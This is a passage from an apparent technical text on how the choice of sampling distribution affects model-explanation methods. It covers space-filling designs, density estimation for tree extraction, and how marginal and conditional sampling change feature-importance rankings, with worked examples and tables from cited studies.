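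A Latin hypercube design with *n* points divides each axis into *n* equal slices and puts exactly one point in each slice of each axis. The construction shuffles the slices of each axis separately, combines the first slice from every shuffled list into a cell for the first point, the second slices into a cell for the second point, and so on, and then places each point at random within its cell. In a ten-point design for the brake controller, exactly two points have speeds above 0.8 and exactly five have distances below 0.5. The design misses hard braking only if both fast points have distances above 0.5, which has probability 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, compared with 35% for ten independent draws.

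The design guarantees evenness only on each axis taken separately. An unlucky shuffle could put all ten points along the diagonal of the square.

Sobol sequences, which Ilya Sobol introduced in 1967, also control how the inputs combine, using a fixed rule instead of random draws. On one axis, a sequence starts at 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, then keeps filling the gaps between earlier points. In two dimensions, each cell of a four-by-four grid contains exactly one of the first sixteen points, as does each of sixteen vertical strips and each of sixteen horizontal strips. An analyst can extend the sequence later without discarding the earlier points.

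Neither design can fill a box with many dimensions. Halving every axis divides the pendulum's box into 128 parts, but it divides a box with 100 inputs into about 10³⁰, too many to place even one point in each. Both designs also spread their points evenly in the box and coordinates the analyst has chosen, so they reduce random error but don't remove the effect of that choice. Hard braking still has a share of 10% in one description of the controller and 5% in another.

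### Two comparisons with training data

Dandl and colleagues tested whether the choice of points used to build a box around a single case matters. They used six datasets, trained four models on each and explained five cases per model. One of their methods, MaxBox, starts with a large box and shrinks it to exclude points with different predictions while keeping as many other points as possible. They ran it once on training data and once on uniform samples.

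They then checked whether each box was maximal, meaning that no side could move outwards without the box including points with a different prediction. They ran this check with both the training data and 1,000 fresh uniform samples.

| MaxBox boxes built from | Maximal when judged on training data | Maximal when judged on uniform samples |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 6% |
| Uniform samples | 23% | 24% |

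Boxes built from training data looked good on that data, but testing them on uniform samples almost always showed that they could be larger. The pattern was the same for two other methods, PRIM and MAIRE, but the differences were smaller. Across all methods, boxes built from uniform samples also had slightly better coverage and precision when judged on uniform samples, but not when judged on training data.

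The comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution, because the uniform sets were also much larger. MaxBox had an average of 184 training points, compared with 1,621 uniform samples. Dandl and colleagues also adjusted the finished boxes using many new uniform samples near their edges. After this adjustment, 41% to 45% of MaxBox boxes were maximal in each of the four combinations, so the original source of the points made little difference. The adjustment took tens of thousands of extra model runs per box.

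Izza and colleagues made a similar comparison with Anchor, a program that looks for a short list of input values that, when held fixed, keep a prediction the same with high probability. They explained decision trees for seven datasets, giving Anchor either the training data or uniformly sampled data, and kept its default target of 95% precision. They measured precision as the share of all combinations of the other inputs' values for which the tree gave the original answer.

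| Dataset | Precision, training data | Precision, uniform data | Average length, training data | Average length, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 76.8% | 93.7% | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| dermatology | 32.9% | 87.2% | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| kr-vs-kp | 69.4% | 97.3% | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| letter | 71.3% | 66.3% | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| soybean | 33.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| spambase | 63.3% | 65.3% | 6.3 | 28.0 |
| texture | 32.2% | 31.6% | 16.5 | 17.5 |

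Uniform data raised precision on five of the seven datasets, by more than 40 percentage points for soybean and dermatology, and lowered it slightly on the other two. The explanations grew longer on six. A likely reason is that inputs in real data tend to vary together, so fixing a few also limits the others, whereas independent sampling lets the rest vary freely.

These figures measure precision only under the uniform distribution. A rule for dermatology that is 32.9% precise over all combinations of values might still be 95% precise for real patients, which the experiment did not test. The mismatch between the two distributions also doesn't fully explain the shortfall in precision, since Anchor missed its 95% target on six datasets even with uniform data. Izza and colleagues point out that Anchor can generate samples outside the input distribution it receives, so the runs with training data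 may have included unrealistic inputs too.

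## Sampling from an estimate of typical inputs

Statistics about ordinary use require a distribution of typical inputs, which the bounds of a box do not determine. The analyst has to estimate this distribution from evidence, choose how to store it, and find a way to sample from it within the region under study.

### Where the estimate comes from

Logs of the system in operation are the most direct evidence of its typical inputs, but they cover only situations that arose during recording. A controller's actions also affect the inputs it receives next, so a log made under one controller may not represent the inputs its replacement will receive.

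Training data are usually easier to obtain, but developers often select or rebalance them to help the system learn, so their proportions may not match those of typical inputs.

A simulator can produce as many records as the analyst wants, but they will share the simulator's peculiarities. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) examines a learned controller that balances a pole on a cart. Swapping left and right should only reverse the controller's actions, but this controller did not respect that symmetry. The paper suggests that the cause was probably the simulation, in which the pole typically fell to the left at first. A shorter workshop paper by the same authors, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), adds that states in which the cart moves right were relatively unexplored. A distribution fitted to such runs would give those states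 low probability, although a real cart might enter them half the time.

Expert judgement is available before any data exist. An engineer can often give a plausible range for each input, but saying how the inputs vary together is much harder, so expert estimates tend to treat them as independent.

### From records to a distribution

The simplest method is to keep the records and draw from them at random. This resampling preserves every relation between the inputs and produces impossible combinations only if the records contain errors. But it never produces new combinations, and a small region may contain no records to draw. In the brake example, a set of 1,000 typical records would often have none in the fast-and-near cell.

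Other methods can also sample inputs that fall between the recorded ones. *Density estimation trees* defines density estimation as approximating an unknown distribution from *N* independent observations. Logged observations are often not independent, since consecutive sensor readings from a single stop count as little more than one observation of a stop.

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every record and averages the bumps. For one input, with records *x*₁ to *x*_N and bumps of width *h*, the estimate is

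*p*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σₖ N(*x*; *x*ₖ, *h*),

where N(*x*; μ, σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Wide bumps blur real gaps in the data, and narrow ones leave gaps that are only accidents of the sample. With many inputs, most of the box is far from every record, and no single width works well.

A Gaussian mixture uses far fewer bumps, called components, and gives each its own weight, centre and spread. The usual fitting method, expectation maximisation, alternates between dividing each record among the components, according to how well each accounts for it, and refitting each component to its share of the records.

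Bastani and colleagues use axis-aligned components, within which the inputs vary independently, so the mixture can represent a relation between inputs only by placing components in different positions. Suppose two inputs are always equal and spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the records lie on the diagonal of a square. If *K* equal components divide up the diagonal, each input has a standard deviation of 1/(*K*√12) within its component. In points sampled from the mixture, the difference between the two inputs then has a standard deviation of 1/(*K*√6), which is 0.41 for one component and 0.04 for ten, although the true difference is always zero.

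Generative models, such as neural networks trained to produce new records that resemble the old ones, can capture relations that a mixture could capture only with a very large number of components. But they may leave out rare kinds of record, and many have no usable density and no direct way to sample inside a box. A generative model is also a learned system, so its own behaviour on unusual inputs is a concern.

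### Drawing inside a box

To use typical inputs in a search like that of Fanoos, an analyst has to sample each box from the typical-input distribution restricted to that box, instead of uniformly. Rejection sampling does this by drawing from the whole distribution and discarding the points outside the box. The fast-and-near cell has a typical weight of 0.001, so getting 100 usable points takes 100,000 draws on average, and smaller boxes take more.

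*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented an early method that avoids the waste. Its program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates a neural network. An ordinary tree-building algorithm has fewer records to work with as it moves down the tree. TREPAN can use the network to classify any number of new inputs, so it considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split. It generates each new input by drawing every variable separately from that variable's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions that lead to the current part of the tree. It estimates these distributions with frequency counts for discrete variables and kernel density estimates for continuous ones.

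Concentrating on likely inputs makes sense for a small tree, which may be unable to match the network everywhere. But the rule draws each variable from its own typical distribution and ignores relations between variables, which undoes most of the benefit in the brake example. Under the typical weights, 15% of inputs are fast and 60.1% are near. Drawing the two variables separately makes 0.15 × 0.601 ≈ 9% of inputs both fast and near, which is close to the 10% under uniform sampling and ninety times the 0.1% among typical inputs.

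A later version of TREPAN partly corrects this by re-estimating each variable's distribution from the training records that reach the current part of the tree. In the brake example, only 0.7% of the fast records are near, so the new estimate would reflect the relation between the two variables. The program adopts a new estimate only if a statistical test shows that it differs from the previous one. Where few records remain, the test rarely detects a difference, so the program usually keeps the distribution it estimated higher up the tree.

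Craven and Shavlik tested the original version on four datasets. Its trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test cases for heart disease, 95.9% for congressional voting, 92.4% for protein-coding DNA and 85.7% for promoters, which are DNA sequences that control when genes are active. The test cases were real records held back from training, so the percentages measure agreement on typical inputs, not on the unlikely combinations that TREPAN also generates.

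### Bastani and colleagues' method

Bastani and colleagues also build a tree that imitates a learned system, but they fit a mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians to the training data. With component weights φⱼ, means μⱼᵢ and standard deviations σⱼᵢ, the density is

*p*(*x*) = Σⱼ φⱼ Πᵢ N(*x*ᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ).

Each part of the tree corresponds to a box in which every input *x*ᵢ lies between a lower limit *s*ᵢ and an upper limit *t*ᵢ, either of which may be infinite. To draw from the mixture inside that box, the program does the following:

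1. For each component, calculate the probability that a draw from it lands in the box. Because the inputs are independent within a component, this is a product:
   *m*ⱼ = Πᵢ [Φ((*t*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((*s*ᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],
   where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.
2. Give each component the new weight φⱼ*m*ⱼ / *Z*, where *Z* = Σⱼ φⱼ*m*ⱼ.
3. Pick a component at random according to the new weights.
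4. Draw each input from that component's Gaussian, truncated to the limits *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ.

This procedure uses every draw, however low the probability of the box. Step 2 is easy to overlook because Bastani and colleagues' formula for the restricted density still shows the old weights φⱼ. The formula is correct only if its truncated Gaussians are left unnormalised.

For the brake controller, suppose the fitted mixture has two components. Town driving has weight 0.85, speeds with mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.15, and distances with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. Motorway driving has weight 0.15, speeds with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.05, and distances with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1. These invented figures roughly reproduce the typical weights of the four cells. They also put about 3.5% of the probability outside the square, on inputs such as negative distances, because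 a Gaussian has no limits. For the fast-and-near cell, the calculation runs:

| Component | Old weight | Chance that speed is in range | Chance that distance is in range | Product of all three | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.85 | 0.00134 | 0.669 | 0.00076 | 80% |
| Motorway | 0.15 | 0.954 | 0.00135 | 0.00019 | 20% |

The products add up to *Z* = 0.00096. In the fast-and-far cell, the same steps give the motorway component a weight of 99.7%.

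The points drawn in the fast-and-near cell tend to lie close to ordinary driving. The town draws average 0.84 for speed, which is only just fast, and the motorway draws average 0.47 for distance, which is only just near. Uniform draws would average 0.9 for speed and 0.25 for distance.

*Z* is the probability of the whole box under the mixture. Fanoos would need this quantity to rank its descriptions by typical use instead of volume, and the sampler already calculates it.

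Changing the draws would also change what a search misses. In the hand-worked search for hard braking, the only surviving starting box covered speeds from 0.5 to 1 and distances from 0 to 0.5. The controller brakes hard on 40% of that box's volume, so 100 uniform draws are practically certain to include a case. Under the mixture, hard braking has only a 1.06% share of the box, and 100 draws miss it with probability 35%. After the cut at speed 0.75, its share of the upper half is 40% even under the mixture, so nearly all the risk of a miss comes from the first step. That 35% risk is still far below the 90% risk for typical draws from the undivided square.

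### How well the extracted trees match

Bastani and colleagues choose each cut by how much it separates the system's outputs. They measure the mixture of outputs in a box *C* as

*H*(*C*) = Pr(*C*) × (1 − Σ_y Pr(*f*(*x*) = *y* given *C*)²),

and choose the cut that most reduces the total. All the probabilities come from the fitted distribution. For the brake controller, a first cut at speed 0.8 reduces the total from 0.18 to 0.10 under the uniform distribution, but only from 0.001998 to 0.001987 under the typical weights. A tree of limited size would therefore spend its cuts on almost any other feature of the controller first. The algorithm also stops when no cut reduces the total. If 1,000 typical draws from the whole square happened to include no hard braking, which has a 37% chance, it would return a tree with no cuts at all.

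The researchers proved that, as the number of draws per cut grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that unlimited draws would give. They assumed that the density is continuous, bounded, and zero outside some finite range, and that no two cuts tie for best. Convergence means that the two trees disagree only on a set of inputs with small probability under the fitted distribution. The result holds even if that distribution does not resemble real inputs, and the limiting tree may still differ from the learned system.

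The extracted trees matched the model better than CART trees did in all twelve combinations of dataset and model tested. CART is a standard algorithm, and here it had only the original training inputs, labelled by the model. Some differences were small, such as for a random forest that classified breast cancers, where agreement rose from 0.945 to 0.957 on the F₁ scale (1 is perfect). For a pendulum controller, the mean squared difference from the controller's output fell from 1.66 to 0.56.

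A comparison with "born-again" trees isolates the sampling method better, because both algorithms used the same fitted mixture. The born-again algorithm uses rejection sampling and gets few new points deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees with each method from a model of diabetes risk, then measured how often two trees from the same method had identical cuts in corresponding places. Increasing the number of draws from 2,000 to 20,000 raised the average from 0.52 to 0.67 for their restricted sampling, but only from 0.22 to 0.25 for born-again trees.

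None of these comparisons included uniform sampling, so they cannot show that typical inputs give better trees than uniformly sampled ones. The test inputs also came from the same source as the training data, which favours a method that concentrates on such inputs.

Agreement on typical inputs can also hide a large difference in behaviour. In the workshop paper, the extracted tree agreed with the pole-balancing controller on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree agreed on 83.8%. But when the trees controlled the pole, the extracted tree received a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree only 35.6, compared with 200 for the original controller. A few wrong actions in critical states can move the cart into states that the test set hardly covers.

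### Regions with few records

A user may ask about a region because it is unusual, and then few records will lie inside it. The sampler still returns as many points there as requested, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. The distribution of those points depends mostly on how the estimator extrapolates from records outside the region.

In the brake example, nearly all the records that determine the town component come from slow driving, but its contribution to the fast-and-near cell depends on how quickly its curve falls three standard deviations above the mean. Replacing the Gaussian for town speeds with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, while keeping the same mean and standard deviation raises *Z* from 0.00096 to 0.0037 and the town component's share of the draws in the cell from 80% to 95%. With enough records, an analyst could tell the two curves apart in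 the middle of the range, but a good fit there does not establish the shape of the tail. If 1,000 independent records include no fast-and-near case, the true probability could still be as high as 0.3%, since a cell with that probability would be empty in about 5% of such samples.

Kernel density estimates have a similar problem. Suppose the record closest to the cell is a fast car at a distance of 0.6, well within the fast range. With a kernel width of 0.05, about 2.3% of that record's weight falls below 0.5 and into the cell. Doubling the width raises this to about 16%, although the data are the same.

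Typical inputs are even harder to estimate when there are many features. Bastani and colleagues' diabetes data had 384 features and only 404 training patients. Their tree predicted a lower risk for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was also present in the patients' records, and a physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received preventive advice. Checking a finding against actual records is a good safeguard, but it is possible only where the relevant region of the input space contains enough records.

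In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) use this scarcity to argue for uniform sampling. Their program, REASONX, answers questions about a decision tree, which may stand in for a more complex model. Some answers are regions of inputs where the prediction would be different. To check such an answer against the complex model, the program draws 10,000 points uniformly from the region and reports the fraction on which the model gives the predicted output. The region can have sloping sides, so the program uses a method called hit-and-run, which draws a line through the current point in a random direction and moves to a random point on the part of the line inside the region.

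State and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling ignores correlations between inputs, so the fraction may differ from the one for real data. They consider estimating a density from a separate dataset and restricting it to the region. They reject this because it requires the extra dataset, and even when one is available, it may have too few observations in the region for a reliable local estimate.

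In one of their examples, a tree that imitates an income classifier predicts an income of at most $50,000 throughout a region, and the classifier's prediction matched on 99.82% of the draws. The region fixes race, sex, type of employer and level of education, so few records are likely to match. But it allows ages from 41 to 90, weekly hours from 1 to 99, capital gains from 0 to 4,243.5 and capital losses from 0 to 1,805. About 8% of uniform draws are people over 80 who work more than 60 hours a week. Almost every draw has both a capital gain and a capital loss, while most people have neither. The 99.82% therefore describes the classifier's behaviour across the region but is weak evidence of its behaviour on the people likely to be in it.

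State and colleagues' objection is strong against using a fitted density to say how common things are within such a region, but weaker against using one to exclude impossible combinations, which requires much less accuracy. In the example of two inputs that are always equal, the corner box where the first is above 0.75 and the second is below 0.25 covers 6.25% of the square's area, although nothing can occur there. A mixture of ten components along the diagonal gives this box a probability below 10⁻³⁰, and the probability would still be below one in a billion if every standard deviation were twice as large. The relation between the inputs holds everywhere, so records from elsewhere are informative about this box even though it contains none.

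To benefit from this, the analyst has to look at *Z*. The restricted sampler divides by *Z*, so it will fill the corner box with points even when *Z* is very small. The estimator must also be able to represent the relation between the two inputs. TREPAN's original rule would draw them separately and give the corner box the same 6.25% as uniform sampling.

An impossible combination and one that has not happened yet can also both have low density. A threshold on *Z* could therefore remove the rare states that Bayani and Mitsch widened the pendulum's box to include. An explicit predicate is safer than a fitted density when the exclusion follows from geometry or physics. If nobody can write the rule down, an analyst can set a very low threshold, sample uniformly from what remains, and list the excluded boxes for review.

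### Balanced training sets and changing use

Only 11.8% of the patients in Bastani and colleagues' diabetes data had the disease, so the researchers balanced the training set. Developers often do this to stop a model from ignoring the rarer class. A distribution fitted to a set with equal numbers of both classes will make diabetes look more than four times as common as it is in the original data.

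Every feature associated with the disease then becomes too common as well. Suppose 60% of diabetic patients and 20% of the others have high cholesterol. The share is 40% in the balanced set, but 0.118 × 60% + 0.882 × 20% = 25% among actual patients. An analyst who knows the original proportions can correct this by fitting a separate mixture to each class and weighting the two by 0.118 and 0.882. The correction works if balancing changed only how many patients are in each class, not which kinds of patient each class includes.

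Populations can also differ between places. Bastani and colleagues compared patients from two healthcare providers:

| Diagnosis on record | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified hyperlipidaemia | 30% | 18% |
| Mixed hyperlipidaemia | 2% | 19% |
| Impaired fasting glucose | 1% | 10% |

The first two diagnoses are both codes for high cholesterol, and the researchers attribute the difference to how the providers reported diagnoses. A patient with mixed hyperlipidaemia would therefore look unusual under a distribution fitted at the first provider but ordinary under one fitted at the second, even if the two providers' patients were equally healthy. Impaired fasting glucose appeared in an explanation of the second provider's model but in none for the first provider's model. Because the providers had different models as well as different patients, the comparison does not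 show how much of the difference came from the input distribution alone.

Changes over time have the same effect, and an overall figure can conceal them. If the motorway share of driving in the brake example rises from 15% to 30%, the probability of the fast-and-near cell rises only from 0.00096 to 0.00101. But fast inputs become about twice as common, so the share of them that leads to hard braking falls from 0.7% to 0.4%. The controller and the uniform figure of 50% stay the same. With a mixture, the analyst can update the two weights and recalculate without refitting the components, provided that town and motorway driving have each stayed the same.

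## How the sampling distribution changes which features seem to matter

People who explain a learned system often rank its input variables, or features, by how much each affects the output. Three widely used methods do this by replacing some feature values with values drawn from a distribution and running the system again. When features are correlated, the choice of distribution can change the ranking and can even assign importance to a feature that the system doesn't use.

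### Three methods that replace feature values

A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of one feature. To find the height of the curve at a speed of 0.9, the analyst sets the speed to 0.9 in every record of a dataset, leaves the other features unchanged, runs the system on the altered records and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other speeds gives the whole curve. For the brake controller with the typical weights, 60.1% of records have a near obstacle, so the curve shows a hard-braking frequency of 60.1% at a speed of 0.9.

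Permutation importance measures how much a system's prediction error increases when one feature's values are shuffled across records. The analyst computes the error on a dataset, shuffles that feature's column, and computes the error again on the altered records. Each altered record combines one record's value for the shuffled feature with another record's values for everything else. In the brake example, shuffling the speeds changes 9.1% of the controller's decisions about whether to brake hard.

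Shapley attribution explains one output at a time, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. The analyst starts from the average output, when no feature of the case is known, and reveals the features one by one. After each step, the analyst averages the output over sampled values of the features that are still unknown, and credits the change to the feature just revealed. The Shapley value of feature *i* is its average credit over all possible orders:

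φᵢ = average over orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of features revealed before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when only those features are known. The credits add up to the difference between the case's output and the average output. Sampled inputs enter through *v*. KernelSHAP, part of the popular SHAP software, builds them by splicing, as Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explains: known features come from the case and the rest from a background record.

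As described here, all three methods use marginal sampling, which replaces a feature's value without regard to the other features. This is different from uniform sampling, because marginal sampling produces each value as often as it occurs in the data. The word "uniform" can mislead here. Researchers sometimes write that they draw background records uniformly, meaning that each record is equally likely, which does not make equal volumes equally likely. For a car at a speed of 0.9, the brake example gives three different answers:

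| How the distance is drawn | Share of hard braking |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the box | 50% |
| From typical distances at any speed (marginal) | 60.1% |
| From typical distances of fast cars (conditional) | 0.7% |

Like uniform sampling, marginal sampling can create combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as a fast car close to an obstacle. If the analyst replaced each speed with one from a record in the same distance band, the controller's output would change on 0.2% of records instead of 9.1%.

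### A feature that the function ignores

The function *f*(*x*) = *x*₁ returns its first feature and ignores its second. Suppose both features have a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and an analyst wants to explain the output of 1 at the point (1, 1). Shapley attribution needs the average output for each set of known features:

| Known features | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
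|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The samplers differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. Marginal sampling then draws *x*₁ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0. Conditional sampling draws *x*₁ from the values that occur together with *x*₂ = 1, and these have mean 0.8. The credits for the two orders are:

- Revealing *x*₁ first gives it a credit of 1 and leaves 0 for *x*₂, with either sampler.
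- Revealing *x*₂ first gives it 0 with marginal sampling, leaving 1 for *x*₁. With conditional sampling, *x*₂ gets 0.8 and *x*₁ gets the remaining 0.2.

Averaged over the orders, the credits for the used and unused features are 1 and 0 under marginal sampling, and 0.6 and 0.4 under conditional sampling. For a correlation of ρ between 0 and 1, the conditional credits are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2, so two nearly identical features share the credit almost equally even though the function uses only one.

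Both calculations are correct. The marginal credits identify the feature that the function uses, and the conditional credits reflect how much an observer can learn about the output from each feature. Uniform sampling can give a third result. Over a box in which both features run from −1 to 3, the average output is already 1, so neither feature gets any credit.

Marginal sampling relies partly on unlikely inputs. About 16% of its draws for *x*₁ are below −1, but *x*₁ is that low in only about 0.1% of cases with *x*₂ = 1. This is harmless here because *f* follows the same rule everywhere.

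Conditional sampling affects permutation importance differently, lowering the importance of the feature the model uses without giving any to the other. If the error is the squared difference from the true value, shuffling *x*₁ raises the average error by 2, while drawing *x*₁ conditionally on *x*₂ raises it by 2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.72. Replacing *x*₂ has no effect with either sampler because *x*₁ alone determines the output.

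Researchers often call marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational", as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does. The term "SHAP value" can refer to either. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, default to marginal sampling. But according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the conditional form has become standard.

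Marginal sampling is much easier than conditional sampling, which needs a distribution of the unknown features for every set of known ones. With 12 features, there are 4,096 such sets. The analyst usually has to estimate these distributions, with all the difficulties of density estimation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values* approaches the problem with neural networks pretrained on many tables. The errors are also hard to quantify. *Semiparametric Inference* reports that two packages for conditional importances provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees, and develops a method for calculating such intervals.

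### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of sampler should depend on the application. They describe marginal attributions as true to the model and conditional attributions as true to the data.

Chen and colleagues studied linear models, for which the marginal credit of a feature is βᵢ(*x*ᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one test they used health survey data on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. Marginal sampling gave it no importance, while conditional sampling gave it some and reduced the importance of the other features. They suggest conditional sampling could help detect bias, because a model that leaves out a sensitive feature may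 still depend on it through correlated features.

In their first application, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub data to predict which borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. They then set the top-ranked features to their means one at a time, up to ten, recording the predicted log odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one, because the conditional ranking can give a high place to a correlated feature that the model hardly uses, and changing such a feature barely changes the applicant's score.

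This result follows almost entirely from the formula. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the prediction by exactly its marginal credit, so no other ranking could do better on this test. The experiment therefore illustrates the argument more than it tests it. It also measures only the model's score, and an applicant may not be able to change one feature without changing others.

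The other application is in biology, where researchers may care more about which genes affect a disease than about a particular model. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. At each position in the list, ranking genes by conditional Shapley value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. Both did better than a random order.

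The conditional ranking helps here because it spreads credit to genes that the Lasso left out. It also spreads credit to correlated genes that are not causes, so a high rank is a reason to test a gene but does not show that the gene matters. Chen and colleagues also found that Elastic Net, a regression method that keeps groups of correlated features together, spreads credit even with marginal sampling. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the sampler.

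### Permutation and extrapolation

Linear models follow the same rule everywhere, but more flexible models may behave strangely where they had no training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give this as the reason permutation importance misleads. In their simplest example, a model's features include sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

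They tested the explanation on simulated data with ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The features were independent except for the first two, which had a correlation parameter of either 0 or 0.9. They generated 2,000 records and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a small neural network and a linear regression. They repeated this 50 times.

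With no correlation, all three models ranked the features correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked the first two features above the three others that had the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regression still ranked them correctly, although its permuted records were just as unrealistic. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a model that extrapolates badly. In a further test, more data corrected the ranking when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the ranks of the two features improved but were still too high with 5,000 records.

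The forest's errors come from how decision trees make predictions. A tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each. When two features are strongly correlated, the records lie along a diagonal, and the corners away from it are empty. Each empty corner still falls in a box, which stretches to one end of the diagonal or the other. Shuffling a feature moves many records into these corners, where their predictions may come from very different training records. The output can then change a lot even if the shuffled feature had no effect on the outcome. Neural networks fail differently; Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on similar data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal.

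They judge correctness against the process that produced the data. But a forest's strange predictions in regions with no data are still part of its behavior, and an engineer who expects unusual inputs may want to know about them. Permutation importance describes the forest fairly for that engineer, but it misleads a scientist who uses the forest to learn which features affect the outcome.

Hooker and Mentch compare several remedies:

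- Draw the feature's new values conditionally on the other features.
- Remove the feature, train a new model and see how much the error grows.
- Shuffle the feature in the training data and train a new model, which keeps the number of features the same.
- Draw conditional values and then train a new model on them.

In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these measures ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. All of them give a feature less importance the more it correlates with another. If two features are copies of each other, removing either one doesn't make the predictions worse, so both score zero even if the prediction depends entirely on them. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle such features together and then retrain.

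Retraining also shifts the analysis to how well the learning method can perform without a feature, which may reveal little about a system already in use. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the model. Other features, such as the time of year, presumably carry much of the same information.

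Since these remedies take more computation, it would help to know when ordinary permutation is good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests:

1. Add an artificial feature of random numbers, unrelated to anything else, and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one of the real features. For each altered record, measure the average distance to the training records that share its final boxes in the trees.
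3. Do the same after shuffling the artificial feature.
4. Test whether the distances for the real feature are larger than chance would explain. If so, shuffling it makes the forest extrapolate.

In simulations with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair. The median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected a pair of features that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. These are strongly dependent but uncorrelated, so a table of correlations would not have shown the dependence. For features with correlations of only 0.25, most p-values fell between about 0.3 and 0.8, and ordinary permutation inflated their importances very little.

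Foote and Krizanc debatably treat conditional permutation importance as the correct answer. For *f*(*x*) = *x*₁, conditional importance was 0.72 and ordinary permutation importance was 2, even though extrapolation caused no errors. Part of the gap between the two measures comes from their different definitions. In one simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features lowest, and conditional permutation ranked them highest. The outcome was apparently a plain sum of all eight features, in which case neither ranking reflects their equal coefficients.

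The test also fails when there are many features, because all distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc saw this with far fewer than 250 features in datasets of 50 to 150 records. They recommend combining the features into fewer, interpretable ones and running the test on those.

### How far the rankings move

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured how much the choice of sampler matters on real data. For each of six datasets, Oh explained 20 predictions of a random forest. Each feature's score was the average change in the output after replacing its value, first with values from any training record and then with values from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar records. Oh judged similarity by the two features most correlated with the one being replaced, so the second sampler is only roughly conditional.

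Oh compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | Tau, 20 nearest records | Tau, 200 nearest records |
|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Wine quality | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Adult income | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Bike sharing | 0.61 | 0.70 |
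| Diabetes | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Medical insurance | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.47 means that the two samplers put about 73% of feature pairs in the same order, and 0.82 means about 91%. The largest changes affected strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude in the housing data. Agreement generally rises with the number of neighbours, as expected, because the two samplers would be identical if the neighbourhood contained every record. The table does not compare two marginal runs with different random draws, so some of the disagreement may be noise. It also covers only a single-feature measure, and Shapley values could respond differently.

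For comparison, Patel changed how a feature was represented but kept the same sampler. Using a random forest trained on the Adult income data, Patel rounded ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands before they reached the model, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. The KernelSHAP credit for age moved by more than its random variation in every case, but the order of the features hardly changed (the median rank correlation was above 0.979). The comparison is rough because Patel's rank measure and attribution method differ from Oh's, but it suggests that measuring one feature more coarsely can change rankings less than changing the sampler.

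### Whether unlikely inputs count as evidence

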